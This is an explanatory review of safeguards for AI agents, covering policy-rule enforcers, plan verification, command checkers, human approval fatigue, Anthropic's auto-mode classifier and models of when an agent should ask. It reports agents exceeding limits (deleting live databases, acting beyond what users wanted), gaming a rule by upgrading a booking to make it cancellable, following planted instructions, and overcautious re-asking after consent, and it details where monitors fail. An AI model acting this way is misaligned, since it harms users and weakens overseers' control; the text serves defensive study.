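Agent-C has two versions. The first is for open-weight models, where Agent-C has access to the probability of each possible next token. It builds the call piece by piece, and if the call breaks a rule, it goes back to the start of the call and makes the same violation less likely on the next attempt. The second is for closed models, whose providers don't reveal all these probabilities. It discards the whole call and prompts the model again. Both versions enforce the rules fully, but on the shop tasks, Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% with the first and 36.5% with the second, which also generated about two-thirds more text.

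### Agent-C, AgentSpec and DynaGuard on the same tasks

Kamath and colleagues used 165 ordinary tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and wrote 34 more in which the customer tries to make the agent break a rule. They measured *conformance*, the share of runs that break none of the stated rules. Across all 199 tasks, conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The next table covers the ordinary tasks. A task counts as completed only if the agent also obeyed the rules.

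| Model and tasks | Conformance alone | Conformance with Agent-C | Completed alone | Completed with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The difference was larger with hostile customers. In the shop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without Agent-C broke a rule in 13 of 17 such tasks and did everything the customer wanted in five. With Agent-C, it broke no rules in those tasks and never did everything the customer wanted.

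The researchers compared Agent-C with two earlier systems, using only the smaller Qwen3 models. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduced rules made of a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, a payment above a certain amount might require the user's confirmation. *DynaGuard* (2025) uses a second language model to judge an agent's output against a policy in plain language. When it finds a violation, it can explain the problem so that the agent can try again. These are the results for Qwen3-32B on ordinary tasks:

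| Safeguard | Shop, conformance | Shop, completed | Airline, conformance | Airline, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

DynaGuard made the agent follow more rules but complete fewer shop tasks, probably because it also rejected acceptable calls. AgentSpec completed slightly more airline tasks than Agent-C with this model, but not with the two smaller models. Kamath and colleagues translated the policies into AgentSpec's format themselves. They say AgentSpec fell short partly because its rules can't refer to the data behind a tool, such as who owns an order.

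With Agent-C's checks, Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds on an ordinary task, compared with 333 seconds without a safeguard and 494 with DynaGuard.

### Checking the plan as well

A check on each call may stop an agent too late, after it has made changes that leave no permitted way to finish its task. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, November 2026) proposed checking the agent's plan before it makes any call. In Soteria, a model writes the plan as a flowchart of tool calls and conditions, partly from ready-made sections for standard jobs such as cancellations. A program verifier then checks that on every path through the flowchart, each call has valid inputs and the agent can't get stuck or break a rule.

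For example, one plan was to look up a booking, check that the customer had made it within the past 24 hours, and cancel it. The verifier rejected this plan because it did not check whether the customer had already flown part of the trip. The planner gets up to eight attempts to correct a plan. During the run, a monitor still tests every call, since the plan may be only partly verified and the controller may depart from it.

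He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks, 164 from τ²-bench and 43 from Toolathlon, a set of longer jobs with files, databases and other software. No run with Soteria broke a rule. The highest conformance without it was 93.0%. The table shows the share of tasks the agent completed without breaking a rule.

| Model | Airline, no safeguard | Airline, Soteria | Shop, no safeguard | Shop, Soteria | Toolathlon, no safeguard | Toolathlon, Soteria |
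|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 34.0% | 60.0% | 20.2% | 35.1% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.0% | 62.0% | 34.2% | 45.6% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 70.0% | 31.6% | 56.1% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0% | 88.0% | 46.5% | 90.4% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

Without a safeguard, Gemini 3 Flash broke a rule in 21 of the 43 Toolathlon tasks. In one, it had to record the best result from a series of experiments. It fetched the list of experiments and wrote the results file without checking what was already in the folder or reading the file back. These rules require precautions, so breaking one doesn't show that the file was wrong. But if the file had contained an error or overwritten earlier work, the agent wouldn't have noticed.

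The plan mainly helps the agent finish the task, and the monitor stops the rule violations that remain. In the airline tasks, verified plans without the monitor still left GPT-5.4 mini with 12 violations and Gemini 3 Flash with 22, and the monitor cut both to zero. In the shop tasks that needed a change, Claude Opus 4.6 without a safeguard made it only 57% of the time. It often gathered the facts and then handed the customer to a person instead. With a plan it always made the change, so much of its improvement in the shop came from guidance rather than blocked calls.

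The size of the gain is uncertain for weaker models. Over five repeated airline tests with fewer planning attempts, GPT-5.4 mini completed 50.8% of tasks with Soteria and 48.0% with AgentSpec, a difference that could be due to chance. Planning is also expensive in conversations, because the system makes a new plan at each turn. An airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without a safeguard.

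### Commands that can't run and edits that land in the wrong place

Some checks don't depend on company policy. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, September 2026) tests whether a shell command can run. Its checker verifies that the command's syntax is valid, the program exists on the computer, and the program accepts the options in the command.

On 9,930 commands for 482 programs, the checker caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The tests for syntax and missing programs caught half of the errors with no false alarms. All the false alarms came from the options test, because the checker failed to extract some real options from the programs' help pages. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command only for bad syntax or a missing program, and giving a warning for a doubtful option.

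Most invalid commands would have produced an error message anyway, so catching them early helps little. Edits to files are more dangerous. If something adds a line near the top of a file after the controller reads it, an edit meant for lines 40 to 52 overwrites the wrong lines and still reports success. In Althoubi's tests, a one-line shift caused edits by line number to silently corrupt 99.1% of files. Edits that named a function replaced the wrong one 12.7% of the time, even in an unchanged file, because two functions had the same name.

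An edit that quotes the text it will replace is much safer, because if that text has changed, the edit finds no match and fails visibly. Accepting text that is only similar makes more edits succeed, but it silently put 2.3% of single edits and 39% of edits with several parts in the wrong place. Althoubi's tool refuses any doubtful match. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of single edits to files that had changed, compared with 98% for the looser matching.

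Althoubi created the invalid commands and the file changes artificially, so the figures don't show how often agents make these errors. The checker also can't detect whether a valid command is harmful, so it would have passed the command that deleted the only copy of the results of weeks of computation.

### What 100% conformance covers

The 100% figures follow from the design of the loop. Agent-C and Soteria run only calls that pass the rules, and the researchers then judged the finished runs by essentially the same rules, so a violation would have meant a bug in the software. The figures don't measure harm that the rules don't mention.

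Yu and colleagues avoided this circularity by scoring the runs with a set of rules they had written by hand, separate from the set their system, Nomos, enforced. The share of changes that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. More than half of the remaining violations in the shop involved two requirements that Nomos had never turned into rules, one limiting where a refund may go and the other barring customers from exchanging an item for the same item.

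The scoring rules originally lacked both requirements too, and the shop's rate with Nomos was 3.3%. The rate doubled when an audit uncovered the gap, although the agent's behavior hadn't changed. He and colleagues also corrected faulty rules and added missing ones while auditing their results, so their 100% applies to the corrected list.

An agent can also satisfy a rule while defeating its purpose. In one airline task, GPT-5.4 mini, running without a safeguard, had to cancel two bookings. It upgraded one to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then canceled both without checking whether any of the flights had already been taken. It still received full marks on the benchmark. Soteria would have blocked the cancellations until the agent checked the flights. But its cancellation rule accepts any booking that a lookup shows as business class, so an agent could apparently still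 upgrade the booking, look it up again, check the flights and cancel.

The guarantee also depends on the check having up-to-date data. Agent-C assumes that no other program changes the data and that all copies of it agree. A busy shop may not meet these assumptions, because a colleague can ship an order between the check and the call. A rule such as "pay only if no payment appears in the account" allows a second payment while the first is still in progress, which is how the strongest models in Li's experiments came to pay twice.

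Some of the facts these rules check may come from the agent itself. Kamath and colleagues added a tool that records the customer's approval, but the agent calls that tool, so it could satisfy the rule by mistakenly recording an approval. Nomos accepts facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, so a claim by the agent that "the user has approved this" has no effect.

A wrong rule can also block good work. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the correct solution. Their cancellation rule was right all 161 times it blocked a call, but a rule about baggage charges was right only 2 times out of 42. In one task, the agent was repeatedly rejected and never found a permitted way to finish. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which also uses formal rules, notes that because a deterministic check always gives the same answer, a wrong rule or a missing exception causes the same error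 every time.

### Who writes the rules

Someone has to turn a policy into rules that code can test. He and colleagues wrote 98 rules for their three sets of tasks. A model produced the first draft, and the researchers spent a few hours on each set, mostly reading the policy and checking the draft.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that more than 90% of the temporal-logic formulas that models write are grammatically valid, but far fewer capture what the original text meant. Yu and colleagues report that a tested set of model-written AgentSpec rules for robots had a precision of about 96% and a recall of 71%, so nearly all the actions the rules flagged were unsafe, but they missed more than a quarter of the unsafe ones.

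Yu and colleagues had a model translate whole policies and examined what went wrong. Of the rules it proposed, 37% for the airline and 13% for the shop could not have worked as written. These are some of the faults, including one from a phone company:

| Written policy | Rule the model produced | Effect | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer first | Block every tool until the agent has identified the customer | Blocks the tools that identify customers, so no conversation can proceed | A comparison with the list of tools |
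| Get confirmation before a change | Require confirmation for eight tools that only look things up or calculate | The customer must approve a check of a flight's status | A comparison with the list of tools |
| Check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment | Block payment requests while a bill is overdue | Refuses 47 of 49 requests in successful past runs | A replay of past runs |

Simple code found the faults in the first two rows by comparing each rule with the tools' descriptions. The phone company's rule was consistent with the tools but wrong about the business, so the researchers found the fault only when they applied the rule to old runs. Neither method finds a requirement that the model left out. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that enforcement can't recover a missing condition, and recommends checking that every relevant requirement in the policy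 has at least one rule.

Kamath and colleagues got a better result when they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the shop's policy into Agent-C's language. The translation included some unnecessary checks, but Qwen3-8B scored the same with it as with the hand-written rules (100% conformance, 42.1% of tasks completed). However, they tested only one small agent and one policy, which already consisted mostly of explicit rules.

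### Open-ended work

Airlines and shops have written policies and a limited set of standard jobs. An agent that builds software or organizes somebody's files usually has neither. Even the 43 of 108 Toolathlon tasks that He and colleagues chose were much harder for Soteria than customer service. Without a safeguard, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of them if violations are ignored and 11.6% if violations count as failures. With Soteria it completed 18.6%, so Soteria helped by the second measure.

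*Sapien* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need a standing policy. Before the agent starts work, a model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes rules for that task alone. The rules block calls that clearly fall outside the request. The agent receives each rejection and can correct itself without involving the user.

A short request may not contain the information a rule needs. Yu and colleagues tested Progent, another system that writes rules for each task, on simulated banking with planted instructions to send money to an attacker. Progent cut the attacks' success rate from 46.5% to 5.6%. Nine of the 16 attacks that still succeeded involved a request to pay a bill "like last month", which didn't name an account, so no rule drawn from it could limit where the money went. Progent's rules were also too narrow for some legitimate work, and the share of harmless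 tasks that the agent completed fell from 79.2% to 62.5%.

Fixed rules stopped all these attacks, but they can also be too narrow. For tasks in the workplace chat program Slack, Yu and colleagues broadened one rule to block messages and other changes aimed at any target the user had not named. Successful attacks fell from 15 in 105 to none, but the agent's success on harmless tasks also fell, from 57.1% to 14.3%. Many of the harmless tasks involved people and channels that the agent had to find by reading.

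Reddy and colleagues limit their method to rules that code can check using the stored data and the call's inputs, such as "Never cancel a flown ticket." Code can't check "Don't delete anything that somebody still needs," because the disk doesn't record who needs a folder. At most, a rule can detect a deletion and hold it until a person decides, a response that *AgentSpec* already includes.

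## What human approval catches, and when a controller should ask

A rule that holds an action until a person decides helps only if the person decides well. People have information that the controller lacks, but they might not notice that an agent is about to delete a database or send a wrong total. In a large experiment in 2026, most people approved a plainly dangerous command.

### What a person knows, and what gets in the way

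A manager who remembers that revenue is usually near $49,000 would question a total of 32,000. People can also become suspicious of data just because it looks odd, and someone who will be held responsible for a lost database has a reason to check carefully.

Human review is harder when an agent acts quickly or makes many requests. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so watching the agent would not have helped. Only a request for approval before the call could have helped. An agent that makes hundreds of calls can produce hundreds of requests, and reviewers start approving them out of habit. People also come to trust an agent that is usually right. Alexey Grigorev was present when Claude Code proposed the command that deleted his course site, and he found the proposal logical. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether".

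In most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, a person could have found evidence of the error, but only by reading the run's record.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar argument about earlier machines in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian summarize it in *Designing for Doubt* (2026) as the claim that taking people out of a process weakens the skills and attention they need when the automation fails. If so, a supervisor may become less ready for an agent's errors as they become rarer.

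### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers answered permission requests while doing coding work in a test environment. They knew they were in a study but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The research firm recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

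Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

The testers had none of their own data at stake, so an engineer guarding a company's live database might do better. But the command was obviously dangerous, while many real errors look reasonable when they happen. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to explain why Claude Code would stop asking for approval by default. The experiment tested only commands, so it doesn't show how many people would question a suspiciously low total.

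In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests. This alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most requests are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. The planted commands are better evidence. Many users also avoid being asked. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests, and by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets practically any command run, for example by allowing every Python program.

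### A second model as the reviewer

In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for individual and team subscribers. A second model, the *classifier*, now reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the process:

1. Reading files, searching and editing files inside the project go ahead without review.
2. For most other actions, the classifier gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
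3. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier examines the action again, this time reasoning in writing.
4. If it still blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and looks for another way.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness hands the decision to the user. If no user is available, it ends the run.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the tools' results. This prevents Claude from persuading it to approve an action and keeps text planted in a web page from reaching it. Hiding the reasoning also made the monitor in the Mythos 5 incident much more sensitive. But without the tools' results, the classifier can't tell whether Claude got a job number in a command from a database or made it up.

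The classifier blocked 89% of the commands that the testers had seen, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed, so adding their refusals to the classifier's would have raised the total only from 937 to 943.

The classifier did less well on real cases. Anthropic collected 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up a set of code changes doesn't authorize overwriting their history. Some of the 52 cases were included only because an employee had refused the action, so people do catch errors of this kind, though the sample can't show how often.

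Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users weren't assigned to either mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A classifier can handle open-ended requests that a fixed rule can't, but it offers no guarantees. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

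### Steps, plans, irreversible actions and finished work

Asking about every call is only one way to involve a person.

| What the person reviews | Requests | What the person can catch | What can get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | One per call | A command that looks dangerous by itself | A harmful order of acceptable steps, or any error once attention fades |
| The plan | One or a few | A wrong goal, method or order | Bad data that arrives later, or a departure from the plan |
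| Irreversible actions | A few | A wrong email, payment or deletion | An earlier error that the request doesn't show |
| The finished work | One | A wrong result, if the person can test it | Anything that has already taken effect outside |

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of single requests, according to Anthropic. They probably read plans more closely, but the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch flawed plans, because a user may reject a sound plan in favor of another approach or approve a flawed one.

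Asking only about irreversible actions saves the most attention during a run. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated, a run of 500 calls would produce about four requests. But a routine, reversible step can set up the damage, as the swapped state file did in the DataTalks.Club case, so the request has to describe the action's effect. "Delete 40,000 orders from the live database, with no verified backup" gives a reviewer much more information than the name of a command.

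Reviewing work afterwards suits programming, where finished changes can wait in a separate copy until someone accepts them. Anthropic points out that people can test and compare software before releasing it, while in law, medicine or finance, checking the work may take as much expertise as doing it. Even in programming, a quick review can miss faulty code. David Loker of CodeRabbit, a code-review company, told Nolan about code that looked valid but would have brought down the live database.

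### Amazon's outages and the reviews that followed

Amazon added human review after an outage that the press linked to an AI tool, although the company disputes the link. In December 2025, customers in one region lost access to AWS Cost Explorer, which shows what they spend on Amazon's cloud services. Last Week in AWS reports that Kiro, Amazon's programming agent, had torn down and replaced part of a live system. According to The Stack, a senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening.

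Amazon blames a misconfigured role, meaning someone had broader permissions than intended, and says any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. In CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the company says that Kiro, by default, asks for authorization before it acts. These accounts are partly compatible, because an agent can do damage through permissions that a person set too broadly. Amazon now requires peer review for access to live systems. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

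In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays a Financial Times report that an internal document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, and that someone deleted this before a meeting on the outages. Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that one, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer stood between the tool and the system but accepted stale data, much as a controller does in silent ingestion.

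Accounts of what changed next conflict:

- Tom's Hardware repeats a report that senior engineers must now approve AI-assisted changes before release.
- Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools false.
- Documents that CNBC obtained mention "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site, according to Roytburg.
- NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, in which engineers must document each change and get two reviews.

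The last two could be consistent with Amazon's denial if the extra reviews apply to every change, not just those made with AI. None of these accounts includes figures on how many errors the reviews have caught.

### A rule for asking

Whether a request is worthwhile depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that the proposed action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, r the chance that the reviewer stops a wrong action, and c the cost of interrupting. If the controller acts without asking, the expected loss is pL. If it asks, the expected cost is c + p(1 − r)L, because the reviewer misses some errors. Asking is better when

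c + p(1 − r)L < pL,

which simplifies to

p × L × r > c.

The next table uses invented values for p and L, and the two catch rates from Anthropic's experiment. Suppose an interruption costs $1.

| Action | p | L | Expected loss, pL | Saved by asking, r = 17% | Saved by asking, r = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite a draft | 5% | $2 | $0.10 | $0.02 | Under $0.01 |
| Email the sales report | 2% | $500 | $10 | $1.70 | $0.50 |
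| Delete the orders table | 0.5% | $100,000 | $500 | $85 | $25 |

The controller should never ask for approval of the draft and should always ask for approval of the deletion. It should ask for approval of the email early in a session but not late, when the reviewer has stopped paying attention.

Even when asking is worthwhile, it may not make the action safe. At a catch rate of 17%, asking reduces the expected loss from the deletion only from $500 to $415. A verified backup would reduce the expected loss far more, because it lowers L itself.

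In an unattended run, c also includes the cost of the time the job spends waiting. If a request at midnight delays the work until morning at a cost of $100, asking is no longer worthwhile even for the deletion, because it saves only $85. With a reviewer who caught half of all errors, asking would save $250 and the wait would be worth it. The controller can reduce c by using the wait to do work that doesn't depend on the answer.

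The rule leaves out one cost, which is that a reviewer may reject a good action. Including it would make asking slightly less attractive.

### How extra requests lower the catch rate

The simple rule treats each request separately, but requests compete for the same attention. Suppose the controller makes n requests in a session, and the average catch rate r(n) falls as n grows. If S is the sum of pL over those requests, their net benefit is

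r(n) × S − nc.

One more request, about an action with expected loss pL, is worth making only if

r(n + 1) × pL > c + [r(n) − r(n + 1)] × S.

The last term is the extra loss from errors that the reviewer now misses in the other requests. It can be large when S includes a database deletion, even if the new request takes only a second to answer.

For example, suppose a session has 100 actions. Four are risky, with an expected loss of $50 each, and 96 are routine, with an expected loss of 10 cents each. Suppose also that the reviewer catches 17% of errors in the first 50 requests and 5% after that, and that two risky actions fall in each half.

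| Policy | Requests | Loss prevented | Cost of asking | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Ask about the four risky actions | 4 | $34 | $4 | $30 |
| Ask about everything | 100 | $23 | $100 | −$77 |

Asking for approval of every action prevents less harm than asking only about the four risky ones, because when the controller asks about everything, two of the risky requests reach a reviewer who is already tired. This would be true even if interruptions cost nothing. Asking only about the risky actions still prevents just $34 of an expected loss of about $210. A classifier that stopped 83% of the errors in those four actions, the rate in Anthropic's real cases, would prevent $166.

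### An agent that learns when to ask

According to Anthropic, when Claude Code stops on its own, it does so to offer the user a choice between approaches 35% of the time, and to get approval or confirmation before an action only 11% of the time. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies whether an agent can learn when to ask by treating supervision as a two-player game.

At each step of the game, the agent proposes an action and chooses either to *play* (act) or to *ask*. At the same time, the person chooses to *trust* or to *oversee*. If the agent asks and the person oversees, the person can replace the action or shut the agent down. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead. The person can't overrule an agent that plays, because the game is meant to isolate what makes an agent defer voluntarily.

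Both players receive the same reward:

R = −λ × [unsafe action] − c₁ × [agent asks] − c₂ × [person oversees],

where each bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This is close to the rule above. If oversight always prevents the unsafe action, then r = 1, and looking at a single step, asking pays when

p × λ > c₁ + c₂.

In the first experiment, the agent had learned a route across a grid, and the researchers then added lava to the grid. The simulated person knew which moves were safe but not where the goal was, and corrected the agent by choosing a safe move at random. λ was 50 and each cost was 0.1, so asking was worthwhile whenever the chance of an unsafe action was above 0.4%. During training, the share of unsafe actions fell from about 15% to zero. By the end, the agent and the simulated person were each intervening on about 28% of steps.

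The second experiment used 144 tasks based on ToolEmu, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. Two versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 114 of the tasks, one playing the agent and the other playing the human. On the other 30 tasks, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. The model playing the human oversaw 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones.

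No real person took part, so these results don't show whether people would supervise this well. The simulated human didn't get tired or approve things out of habit, and its oversight always made a risky step safe. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, the testers usually let the dangerous command through.

Overman and Bayati also prove that, under certain conditions, the person is not made worse off when the agent gains by acting without asking. This is true by definition when the agent and the person share a reward. The more general result assumes, roughly, that the person never benefits directly from being asked more often. Bainbridge's argument gives a reason to doubt that assumption, because occasional requests may help a supervisor maintain their skills.

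A controller that decides when to ask also needs a realistic estimate of p. If it treats half a table as the whole, it has no sign that its total is wrong, so it would probably send the report without asking.

### Informed abstention

In June 2026, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian proposed basing the decision on missing preconditions instead of the model's confidence. They call this *informed abstention*: code outside the model blocks the next tool call, names what is missing and starts a specific remedy. They distinguish three kinds of gap:

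| Gap | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The user says "Give Sarah a $500 bonus", but there are two Sarahs and the form needs a reason | Ask for exactly the missing details |
| Verification | The agent has restarted a server but can't confirm that it is running | Make one limited check, then continue or hand over to a person |
| Authority | The agent is about to pay a $5,000 bonus that nobody has explicitly approved | State the exact action and its consequences, and ask for approval |

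Company policy, not the model, should determine which actions need approval. Each pause for approval leaves a record, so an auditor can tell a justified stop from a crash.

They argue for the method by pointing out that current tests reward guessing, because many score only the final result. They also cite evidence that graders of web agents give the same score, zero, to an agent that stops and to one that leaks a user's credit card number. Training on such scores would favor agents that keep going, a tendency they call "compliance bias".

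The study tested seven models on simulated personnel and server tasks, with 120 requests that should make the agent pause and 24 that the user had already authorized. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Paused when it should: no policy | Policy in the prompt | Checks in code | Completed authorized requests: no policy | Policy in the prompt | Checks in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
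| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 83.3% | 90.0% | 79.2% | 4.2% | 91.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% | 63.3% | 87.5% | 91.7% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 75.8% | 90.0% | 29.2% | 8.3% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 81.7% | 90.8% | 45.8% | 62.5% | 91.7% |

When the policy was only in the prompt, GPT-4o completed one of the 24 authorized requests. Some models kept asking for confirmation after the user had given it, which would waste a reviewer's attention. The checks in code made every model pause more reliably. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the remaining 9 to 12.5% to cases where the model stopped on its own before calling a tool, which left no record of why.

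The comparison probably overstates what the checks achieved. The prompt for the "no policy" setting told the model not to delay, which encouraged it to carry on. The prompt for the setting with checks added an instruction to go ahead if the user had already confirmed, which may account for some of the rise in completed requests. The checks also relied on another model, GPT-4o, to judge whether the user had consented, and Anthropic's classifier made most of its mistakes on consent.

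The study measured whether agents paused, but not whether people then gave the right answer. The question "Which Sarah?" is probably easier to answer well than a request to approve a command, because the reviewer can't answer it by clicking "yes". But the checks, like any fixed rules, cover only the preconditions that someone has listed.
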